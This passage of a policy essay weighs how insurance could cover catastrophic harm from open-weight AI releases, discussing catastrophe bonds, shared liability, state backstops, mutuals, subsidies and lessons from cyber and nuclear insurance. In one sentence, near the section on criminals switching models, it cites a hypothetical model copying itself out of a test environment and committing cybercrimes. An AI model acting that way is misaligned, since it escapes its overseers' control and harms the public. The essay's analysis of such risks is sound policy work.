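Investors in a catastrophe bond put up all the money at the start, and a trust holds it, so payment to victims doesn't depend on the investors' finances. This makes the bonds the most reliable layer of the tower once triggered, and also one of the most expensive. At the 10–14% a year that AI Frontiers assumes, the $5 billion layer would cost $500 million to $700 million annually. Ten developers could share one bond, but investors would charge more because they could lose their money if any of the ten triggered it.

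Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues, who attribute this to the cost of putting up the full amount. Some supporters hope that bond prices would reveal what investors privately know about AI risk. Trout and colleagues are sceptical, because developers know much more than investors do and somebody would still have to assess the risk before the sale. Martin Eling is somewhat more hopeful, and suggests in the study described by Homeland Security News Wire that such capital-market tools could become increasingly important as AI and the data on incidents develop.

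Bonds also expire while the released weights are still in circulation. Investors in a three-year bond get their money back after three years unless a catastrophe has happened, and they may refuse to reinvest if the model now looks more dangerous, as insurers may at an annual renewal. A bond behind an open-weight release should therefore last as long as the policy below it, though investors would want a higher return for tying up their money for ten years.

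### Making rivals pay

Above the bonds, the tower relies on other developers. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that when one frontier company causes more damage than it can pay for, all the others should cover the rest. American states already have a similar system for insurers, in which guaranty associations help pay claims after a member becomes insolvent. Each AI company's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on its computing power, its models' parameter counts and its revenue from AI products.

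In the $30 billion column of the table, rivals must pay $20 billion. Three rivals with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20 would pay $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. This layer is cheap to set up because they pay nothing until the catastrophe happens. But a company that owes $4 billion may not have it, and its share would then fall on the other two or on the victims.

Friedman considers several points at which rivals could start paying. The cleanest option is to wait until the responsible company has spent everything it has, because this gives the company the most reason to take care. A rich developer's remaining wealth would then form a layer that the table leaves out, to be spent before its rivals paid anything. Friedman worries that bankrupting a company could interrupt valuable safety work or put its assets in the hands of less scrupulous owners. He therefore suggests alternatives, such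 as a fixed dollar threshold, and would allow the rivals' payments to be loans that the company has to repay. Part of his worry doesn't apply to open-weight models, because less scrupulous people can already download the weights.

His formula would need changing for open weights, which his article doesn't discuss. Because the risk score rises with revenue, a company that gives its weights away and earns nothing from them would score lower than one that sells access to a model of the same size, trained with the same computing power. A better formula would include test results for altered versions of each model and whether the developer has published the weights.

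Shared liability also has no effect if courts rarely hold anyone liable, as Friedman acknowledges. This limitation is serious when victims can't show which model an attacker used. A legislature could relax the rule for this layer by requiring victims to show only that the model came from one of the participating companies. Victims would be more likely to get paid, but careful developers would pay more often for harm caused by careless ones.

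The rivals might also be poorest when they owe the most. Trout and colleagues note that leading AI-related companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, and that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a market crash. In a crash, developers that had planned to sell stock to pay their share would get much less for it. Insurers would also lose money on their investments, so several layers of the tower could weaken at once.

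### The state as the last layer

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents, already combines private and public money. Trout and colleagues describe three tiers. Conventional insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. The two private tiers would easily cover the power company attack, but only 9% of a $150 billion loss.

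Trout and colleagues credit the arrangement with giving private insurers the confidence to take on more nuclear risk. The arrangement has also earned the government a modest surplus. One severe accident could cost far more than the government has collected, so the surplus doesn't prove that the government charged enough.

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, created after September 11, also brought private insurers back with a promise of federal money. Trout and colleagues call this program, unlike Price-Anderson, "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An AI backstop could avoid this by charging developers a fee that rises with the danger of their models, like the one described earlier for harm above the policy limit.

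Trout and colleagues argue that the state has effectively already promised to pay for private companies' disasters, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe. This is their reply to the objection that the state shouldn't make such a promise. If it commits in advance, it can ask for something in return, such as fees, better security or more openness about test results. The argument is particularly strong for open weights, because by the time a catastrophe happens, the developer has already published the model and the government has nothing left to bargain over.

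The state might also have to pay when no other layer does. If the attacker used a model from a foreign developer outside the scheme, or if nobody can identify the model, the insurers, the mutual and the rivals may owe nothing. A taxpayer-funded compensation fund could pay those victims from the first dollar. Legislators would have to decide whether the fund pays victims abroad, since anyone anywhere can use the weights.

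### What open-weight developers could afford

The effect of a law requiring $1 billion of cover would vary widely among open-weight developers. The premium in the earlier example was $20.6 million a year, with good test results and insurers holding only a fifth of the limit.

A large company with $50 billion in cash would hardly notice that. It might do better to skip the insurers and put $1 billion into a trust, if the law allowed it. Its larger worry would be shared liability, which could cost it billions after a release it had nothing to do with.

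A start-up with $60 million in the bank would spend about a third of it on the first year's premium. It couldn't afford a ten-year policy bought at release, which would cost $159 million. It could instead keep the weights private and offer the model through its own service, where monitoring might make cover cheaper, or sell itself to a larger company. Either choice would leave one fewer independent developer publishing weights, even if the model was harmless.

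A university may own enough to pay a large claim, but it is unlikely to spend $20.6 million a year so that one research group can publish a model. A volunteer group may have no company or bank account, in which case nobody could sign the policy. Its members would have to find a sponsor, such as a foundation or hosting platform, willing to become the insured publisher.

The fourth kind of developer can afford cover but earns nothing directly from downloads. One example is a chipmaker that wants to give away a model because people who run it would buy more chips. The release would add $15 million a year to its profits and be worth another $200 million a year to users. In the earlier example, a model with good test results caused $50 million a year in expected harm, so the public would be better off if the chipmaker published the model. But the chipmaker would have to pay $20.6 million to earn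 $15 million, so it keeps the model closed. A fee covering the full expected harm would make the release even less attractive.

### Who would share a mutual with them

Smaller developers might get cheaper cover from a mutual, but only if its other members accepted them. Closed developers have a good reason to charge an open developer more, since the open developer can't monitor its users or withdraw its model. They also have a commercial reason, because free models compete with the services they sell. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason explained a high price. Informed forecasts of the same catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of 200, so a majority of closed developers could defend almost any surcharge.

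Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals, although they compete for clients and could buy ordinary cover. This shows that rivals can run a mutual together. But law firms sell similar services in similar ways, and none gives away a version of what the others charge for.

He suggests that an AI mutual could offer basic cover to firms that meet minimum safety standards, and more cover to those that adopt additional practices. Whoever wrote the standards would influence which firms could qualify. If the standards required members to watch for abuse and cut off suspicious users, no publisher of open weights could qualify. A standard based on how dangerous a model becomes after an attacker alters it would apply to every firm.

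Friedman also raises the possibility of an explicit antitrust exemption, so that companies can cooperate on safety without fear of lawsuits. The exemption could remove one of the few legal remedies for an open developer that the mutual excludes or overcharges. A legislature that granted it should also require the mutual to admit any developer that meets the standards, and let an independent body hear appeals about prices.

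Open developers could form their own mutual instead. They wouldn't depend on closed rivals, but they would have less money to pool. They would also share more of the same risks, because developers often build on each other's published weights and one dangerous ability could turn up in several members' models. The richest members would be paying mainly to protect the others, and might prefer to insure themselves.

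### A threshold, a subsidy or a levy

The simplest way to protect small developers is to exempt them from an insurance law, for example by copying the revenue and computing thresholds in the Illinois audit law. Universities, volunteers and most start-ups would then need no policy. But a publisher's lack of money doesn't make its model safer. A small company could retrain someone else's powerful model and publish the result without insurance, and a large company could pay a small partner to publish for it.

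A threshold based on danger would avoid this. Any developer could publish a model without insurance if the model's most dangerous altered version stayed well below an agreed level of risk. But somebody has to make and test the altered versions, and a small developer may not be able to afford to. A government institute could do this free for small developers, though it would need enough staff to avoid long delays.

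The state could subsidise the premium for models above the threshold. If it paid 90% of the whole premium, the developer's saving from good test results would also shrink by 90%. Subsidising only the capital charge would be better, because that charge doesn't depend on the results. In the earlier example, the capital charge and its share of running costs and profit come to $20 million a year.

| Yearly premium for $1 billion of cover | After poor results | After good results |
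|---|---|---|
| Full premium | $26.25 million | $20.63 million |
| State pays for the capital | $20 million | $20 million |
| Developer pays | $6.25 million | $0.63 million |

With the subsidy, the developer's bill falls by 90% when its model is safer, compared with 21% without it. The start-up could afford the bill, and the chipmaker would publish. But the capital charge is a real cost even when taxpayers pay it. Some releases won't be worth $20 million a year to the public, and the state would need a way to turn those down.

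A levy on AI infrastructure spending could pay for the subsidy without general taxes. Trout and colleagues put technology companies' spending at about $400 billion a year, and plans for 2026 are already well above that. A 0.1% levy on $400 billion would raise $400 million, enough to pay the capital charge for twenty releases. Closed developers would object that they were financing their competitors, and a hospital buying chips to read scans could say it had nothing to do with the risk. The levy also wouldn't make anyone more careful, because a company would owe the same amount whatever it published.

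The danger threshold and the capital subsidy would work best together, with free testing for small developers and a levy to pay for the subsidy and the testing. Some small developers would still find cover too expensive after poor test results. The remaining $6.25 million mostly covers the claims the insurer expects to pay, so a developer that can't afford it would be leaving other people to bear the risk of its release.

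## Judging whether insurance would limit the risk from open-weight releases

An insurance scheme with enough capital can pay the victims of a catastrophe. It is harder to tell whether it also makes the catastrophe less likely, because the evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia, who found strong evidence that drivers take less care once they have insurance. He also cites Jin and Vasserman, who found that drivers became 30% safer after letting an insurer monitor them.

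### When insurance makes customers safer

In a framework published in December 2025, Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where companies would otherwise take too little care. A company that understood its risks perfectly, planned for the long term and had to pay for all the harm it caused would already take the right amount of care, so insurance could only make it more careless. Where companies do take too little care, insurers' inspections, prices and refusals to insure must increase care by more than being insured reduces it.

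He finds several such pressures among frontier AI developers. They are competing for a very large market, and each pays the full cost of its own safety research while its rivals can copy the results. One company's accident could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so each would like the others to do the careful work. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect disasters that haven't happened yet. An insurer can counteract some of these pressures because it doesn't mind which of its customers wins the market.

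Trout expects insurance to work best for rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. A power tool that injures its buyers will lose sales, so its manufacturer has a reason to make it safer even if nobody sues. People who live near a nuclear plant can't put the same pressure on its operator by buying elsewhere. Companies also learn what to fix from frequent small accidents, whereas a manager who stays three years may never see the disaster that her decisions made more likely. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse, while cover for large accidents such as oil spills seems to have reduced them.

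The kind of insurer matters too, because mutuals and specialist insurers have the best records on safety. A single insurer covering a whole industry also keeps more of the benefit of its safety research, because no competitor can take the customers it has made safer. Trout therefore recommends compulsory cover for the few developers at the frontier, with limits of about $2 billion or more and no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological and chemical weapons. After talking to insurers, he thinks a few might sell hundreds of millions of dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers didn't.

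He would also stop developers from satisfying the law through a captive, an insurance company that insures only the business that owns it. A captive can pay claims, but it is unlikely to refuse cover to its owner. The same objection applies to letting a rich open-weight developer put $1 billion in a trust instead of buying insurance. The victims would be just as well protected, but no outsider would have to approve the release.

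### The warning from cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the cyber insurance market grew without insurers doing this, and they expect the same of AI insurance.

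Cyber insurers assess customers mainly with long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. Because the answers are a poor guide to security, most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that doubles its security budget may pay the same premium as before.

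*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many insurers avoid more accurate assessments because they fear losing clients to less demanding rivals. Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in claims in 2019 and 2020 from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. After an attack, lawyers provided by insurers sometimes don't want investigators to record which protections the company had, because victims could use the record in court. Leaving this out can reduce what the insurer pays, but it also loses information that could help prevent the next attack.

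Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve the information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire, and they agree on certain protections to require, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

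Trout also points to insurers' finances. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was only 32.4% that year. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on criminals exploiting the hurried move to remote work during the pandemic. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims from 2019, before the pandemic, so remote work can't be the whole explanation.

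A low loss ratio is evidence only that insurers charge enough to cover their claims. An insurer can profit from customers whose security never improves, and Trout accepts that overall profits don't prove that insurers price each customer accurately. Market growth isn't good evidence of safety either. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to develop as cyber insurance did, and cyber insurance is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. Similar growth in AI insurance would help companies looking for cover, whether or not it prevented any attacks.

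Trout also argues that crude premiums can do some good. He distinguishes a company's activity level from its care level. For a driver, activity is how many miles she drives, and care is how cautiously she drives. A premium based on a company's size ignores care, but it restrains activity by making growth more expensive. If developers are racing to deploy their models too widely and too soon, that restraint could reduce harm.

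Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about discounts, because a discount for good security improves security only if the insurer can tell who deserves it. Trout also seems right about minimum requirements, since an insurer can require a protection without knowing exactly how much it is worth.

An insurer of open-weight models has better information about the product than a cyber insurer does, but worse information about claims. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, partly because they can't tell whether the controls a customer claims to have exist. An open-weight developer can hand over the whole model for testing, whereas a company can't hand over a sprawling computer network. But Schwarcz and Wolff warn that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

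### Careful customers and careful behaviour

A study could find that insured companies suffer far fewer attacks than uninsured ones even if insurance prevented none, because insurers may accept mostly careful companies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 500 are careful and have a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and 500 are careless and have a 6% chance. Insurers accept 400 of the careful companies and 100 of the careless ones, and do nothing to make any of them safer. On average, 14 of the 500 insured companies would suffer a serious attack each year, compared with 26 of the 500 uninsured ones.

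| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected attacks a year | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 400 | 100 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Uninsured | 100 | 400 | 26 | 5.2% |

The insured companies suffer barely half as many attacks, although nobody has changed their behaviour. More careful customers can also choose to buy more insurance. People who buy more insurance against natural disasters tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more. Among the monitored drivers, safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and they became safer still afterwards. Only that later improvement is a reason to think monitoring works.

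Under a mandate, every developer the law covers has to buy insurance, so insured developers can't look safer merely because careful ones chose to buy it. If the law also forbids publishing a model without cover, an insurer can block a release by refusing to insure it, whereas a careless company in a voluntary market can publish uninsured. Screening that only affects who is insured in a voluntary market could therefore prevent harm under a mandate, provided that insurers refuse the dangerous models.

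### Nuclear power and other precedents

Supporters of insurance as a safety tool often cite nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators realised they could suffer huge uninsured losses of their own. Trout and colleagues describe how the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to accredit operators, inspect one another's plants and share incident data. The mutual insurer NEIL backed the institute and rewarded good results with lower premiums. According to Trout, critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold while each plant produces more energy, and he gives insurers a good deal of the credit.

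Nuclear insurers also estimated the risk of accidents more accurately than the government did. In a 1981 report that Trout cites, Chernick and colleagues inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's latest estimate was once in 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies one accident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200. Later accident data supported the insurers' figure. Insurers also vary prices between plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers harm to the public, sends engineers to inspect each site, and its ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports.

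It is hard to know how much insurance contributed to the improvement in safety, because the government licensed and inspected the same plants throughout, operators gained decades of experience, and Trout doesn't estimate the separate effect of each. The mutual also insured operators against their own losses. A careless operator may destroy its own plant, worth billions of dollars, which gives it a reason to be careful. The publisher of an open-weight model lacks that reason, because someone could use the model to shut down a power grid without damaging the publisher's own computers. Trout notes that moral hazard is usually worse in insurance against harm to others.

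Medicine and cars provide further precedents. Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led American anaesthesiologists and their insurers to pool confidential claims and use them to develop better practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted these practices. Over two decades the death rate among patients fell by 90%, to about one in 100,000, and Trout and colleagues report wide agreement that the project was a major cause. They also credit insurers' crash ratings with much of the 27% fall in the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover between 1995–1999 car models and 2010–2016 models.

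In both programmes, investigators could regularly trace accidents to a cause. Misuse of open weights may produce few traceable incidents, and these may come to light years after the release.

### Criminals can switch models

Like the accidents for which Trout recommends insurance, the attack on the power company is rare and very costly, and its victims aren't the developer's customers. But it is also a crime, and Trout limits his claims to accidents, adding that insurers "will never replace the police." His example of a suitable risk is a model that copies itself out of a test environment and commits several major cybercrimes. A developer can prevent that by securing its own computers, whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

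Insurance can encourage crime. For example, kidnappers may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay the ransom. This effect should be small for open weights, because an attacker collects nothing from the developer's policy. A bigger problem is that attackers can switch to another model. Suppose four equally capable open models are each used in ten attacks a year, and one developer makes its model useless for attacks. If eight of its model's ten attacks move to the other models, the developer's claims fall to zero and its insurer gives it a large discount, but the total number of attacks falls only from 40 to 38.

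The best reply is that insurers could impose the same minimum standard on every developer, so that attackers have no easier model to switch to. Kidnap insurance is a partly encouraging precedent. Trout reports that a few insurers dominate that market and that this has helped them limit the incentive to kidnap. But a common standard would not reduce the risk from dangerous open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

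### Harm above the limit

An insurer that can lose at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an attack costs $2 billion or $200 billion. This is why the developer in the earlier pricing example saved little more than a cent in premiums for each dollar of expected harm it prevented.

Existing solvency rules don't ensure that insurers could pay for a rare catastrophe. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable risks with 99.5% confidence, which means failing no more than about once in 200 years. An insurer whose only serious threat was a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.05%, or about once in 2,000 years, could meet that standard while holding far too little to pay the claim. A law requiring catastrophe cover would therefore need its own capital rule.

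Trout replies that raising an already high limit further probably wouldn't make insurers or developers much more careful. An insurer with $2 billion at stake has to study the model in advance rather than wait to learn about the risk from claims. This argument is persuasive when the same precaution prevents smaller and larger disasters. For example, removing virology from the training data could make both a local outbreak and a pandemic less likely. The argument is less persuasive for the most expensive precautions. Withholding the weights of a very capable model may be worthwhile only because of the harm above the limit.

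### Whether to publish and how carefully

Trout's defence of crude prices works best for a company that charges for use, because a premium based on revenue rises as more people use the model. A developer that gives its weights away has little revenue, so it would pay the least under the same formula, even though nobody can monitor how people use its model. A flat premium, as in the earlier pricing example, would deter publishers with little money more than those with dangerous models.

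Activity is also harder to adjust with open-weight models. A driver who finds her premium too high can drive less, but a developer can't reduce how much people use a model after publishing its weights. A high premium can prevent a release, but after the release it can only discourage the next one.

Insurers would do better to set conditions for coverage than to rely on premiums. An insurer could require every developer to have outsiders retrain its model before release and to filter hazardous biology out of the training data, without estimating exactly how much either step reduces the risk. These conditions would guarantee a minimum of care but wouldn't reward developers for exceeding it.

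The insurer might also benefit from keeping the minimum low. Under negligence law, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer could therefore be reluctant to fund safety research that raises the standard, since its customers would lose more lawsuits. He prefers strict liability partly for this reason. Alternatively, the government could set the minimum.

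### Developers outside the scheme

In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models, all from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). Chinese companies remain among the leading publishers of open weights in late 2026. An American law could require them to buy insurance before doing business in the United States, but it couldn't stop them from publishing weights in China or stop an attacker from downloading them there.

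The comparison with shipping fails here because an oil tanker has to dock at a terminal, which can turn it away if it has no insurance, while an attacker can get a model's weights from any computer that holds a copy.

The effect of a strict national law therefore depends on how capable foreign open models are. Suppose the law persuades every American developer to keep its best model closed. If a foreign open model is just as capable, attackers lose almost nothing, and American researchers come to depend on foreign developers. If the American models would have been a year ahead, the law gives defenders about a year to prepare. A regulator would have to measure this gap often for each type of attack.

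The best reply is that many foreign developers want customers abroad. Governments could require cloud companies, public agencies and large businesses to use only insured models, giving foreign developers a commercial reason to submit their weights for testing. At least one Chinese developer, Z.AI, has shown an interest in managing these risks by helping to write the framework for open-weight models described earlier. But a developer that wants prestige more than sales, or one whose government objects to foreign testers, could still ignore the scheme.

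### Publishers that insurers can't charge

Someone can publish weights under a false name or through a company with no money, and a thief can publish weights that the developer meant to keep private. An insurer can't influence a publisher it can't find, and it has little influence over a company that expects to close before any claim arrives.

Asbestos caused a similar problem. Workers' exposure to the dust in the 1950s and 1960s led to very costly lawsuits decades later. Trout explains that a deductible, the part of a claim that the insured company pays, does nothing to encourage care if that company no longer exists when the claim arrives.

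However, most anonymous publishers will be altering a model that somebody else trained, because training a frontier model from scratch takes a lot of money and computing power. If the original developer's policy covers altered versions, its insurer has a reason to find out before release how easily a stranger could make the model dangerous. A policy bought at release also stays in force if the developer goes bankrupt. Stolen weights remain a gap, which the insurer of a closed developer could help close by testing the model as if it were open and charging according to the chance that someone steals it.

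### What fewer open models would cost

An insurance rule that pushed developers towards closed models would make safety research harder. O'Brien and colleagues repeatedly attacked a model's weights to measure how long filtering its training data protected it. Outside researchers can repeat such work only if they have the weights. Insurers need this research to decide which safeguards deserve a discount, so a rule that ended most open releases would also leave them knowing less about the risks they cover.

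If open models disappeared, competition would also suffer. More customers would move to the three providers that already dominate AI deployments, so the scheme would increase accumulation risk.

Defenders would also be worse off if new open models stopped appearing. A hospital or power company may be unwilling to send details of its network to an outside service, but it can run an open model on its own computers to look for weaknesses. Without new releases, it would have to rely on old models, while well-funded attackers could look for stolen or foreign alternatives.

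An insurer has no financial reason to count these benefits. It pays if a release leads to a catastrophe, but earns only the premium even if the release helps to cure a disease. It will therefore tend to refuse to cover some models that would do more good than harm. This bias is more serious with the monopoly insurer that Trout prefers, because a developer it turns away cannot go to another insurer.

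Trout's main reply is to keep the mandate narrow, so that it applies only to the few developers at the frontier. If smaller ones had to join, their required cover could depend on their level of activity. He adds that American law shields insurers from much antitrust regulation but not from liability for an open boycott, so a mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily. These protections would probably be enough for most university and start-up models, but they are less adequate for a frontier model with large benefits and large dangers. A public body should make the final decision about such a model, because it can consider the people who would benefit from the release as well as those who might file claims.

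### Insurance compared with other policies

Governments could limit the risk in other ways. A release threshold would forbid developers from publishing a model if testers could make it too dangerous. Licensing would require a developer to get government permission before training or publishing a powerful model. Governments could require staged access by law, as an insurer might in its policy terms. They can also strengthen defences outside the model, for example by making DNA screening compulsory.

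| Policy | Effect on a criminal with downloaded weights | Reach over foreign or anonymous publishers | Cost to harmless open models | Pays victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Depends on steps taken before release | Weak | High without exemptions or subsidies | Yes, up to the limit |
| Release threshold | Denies him models that fail the test | Weak | Mainly the cost of testing | No |
| Licensing | Denies him models the government rejects | Weak | Delay and paperwork for every applicant | No |
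| Staged access | Gives defenders time to prepare | Weak | Delay | No |
| Outside defences | Can stop him whichever model he uses | Strong | Almost none | No |

Outside defences work best against the criminal misuse that insurers control poorly. A DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order doesn't need to know which model helped the customer write it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, screening combined with rules to keep models closed and protected cut the forecast risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds. Screening does nothing about cyberattacks, for which the equivalent defences are repairing software quickly and making sure a power company can run its network by hand.

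A release threshold could achieve much of what compulsory insurance achieves when insurers refuse cover, without the capital charge that made up most of the premium in the earlier example. However, officials would have to judge the tests, and unlike insurers, they would lose no money if they judged badly. Claims are so rare, though, that losses may not discipline insurers for many years. Trout also points out that government agencies would struggle to assess these models, because almost all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry. Governments can still act without insurers. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues reported that national security concerns had helped to block or delay wider release of models such as Mythos.

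Licensing would let officials check a developer's security and testing as well as the finished model. If it covered every developer, it would delay many harmless releases to catch a few dangerous ones. Staged access is less burdensome and gives defenders time to prepare, but it can't make a model safe to publish if the danger will still be there in six months.

Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that require companies to report harm and carry out audits and tests early on. They think the government waited too long for insurers to collect data on cyberattacks. California passed the country's first law on reporting data breaches in 2002, but Congress didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators will find AI just as hard to understand as insurers do.

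Reporting rules alone give developers a weak financial reason to take care. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's transparency law for frontier AI limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But reporting would also help insurers, which is why Trout supports it. He also worries that relying on private insurers could stop governments from building their own expertise. Insurers can sometimes help regulators, though, as they did when they lobbied for mandatory airbags.

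These measures would work best together. Outside defences are worth having with or without insurance. A threshold could keep the most dangerous models private, including those whose possible harm is far above any policy limit. Insurance would then cover models that pass the tests but still carry some risk, and pay victims if the tests were wrong.

### Signs that a scheme is working

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether the scheme works, so a regulator has to measure things that change sooner. If the scheme halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.25%, the chance of five years without one would rise only from 97.5% to 98.8%, so five years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of success.

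Prices are the easiest place to start. If two developers of similar size publish models of similar ability, and one model is much harder to make dangerous, its developer should pay noticeably less or get better terms. If, after two or three years, premiums depend almost entirely on revenue, AI insurance is repeating the history of cyber insurance.

The safeguards should also improve. Each year, the regulator could give an independent team a fixed budget to attack newly published models, and record how much money and time each safeguard withstood. It should compare each developer's results before and after joining the scheme, and compare them with the results of developers outside it. Suppose the cost of defeating safeguards rises from $100 in the first year to $50,000 in the third for insured models, and from $100 to $40,000 for uninsured ones. Most of the improvement in the insured models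 probably came from general progress in research.

Records of underwriting decisions would show whether insurers were using their power over releases well. The regulator could count how often an insurer asked for a safety change before release and how often the developer made it. An insurer that never asks for changes may be approving models without properly checking their safety. One that refuses to cover nearly every open model, including those that government testers consider harmless, is protecting itself to the public's detriment. The regulator could also test insurers by secretly submitting a model with a known dangerous weakness and seeing which insurers find it.

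Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for others, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. The number of reports will probably rise at first because people will start reporting incidents they used to hide, so a rise wouldn't by itself show that insurance is failing to limit the risk. It would be more useful to check whether the same kind of failure keeps happening after insurers have learned about it.

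Another clue is how much of the risk insurers keep themselves. Nuclear insurers passed less of it to reinsurers as they gained experience. AI insurers that do the same are probably becoming more confident in their tests. If they instead add exclusions, or spend more on lawyers than on testing, they are finding ways to avoid claims without preventing harm.

The regulator should track the scheme's drawbacks over the same period. It could measure how many universities, start-ups and volunteer groups still publish models that pose little danger, how many developers move their releases abroad, and how much of the market the three largest providers hold. It should publish its targets for all these measures before the scheme begins, because supporters and opponents could both find numbers to support their case afterwards. The law could also expire after five years unless the legislature renews it,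 so that insurers, who would lose premiums if it expired, would have to show that the scheme had met its targets.
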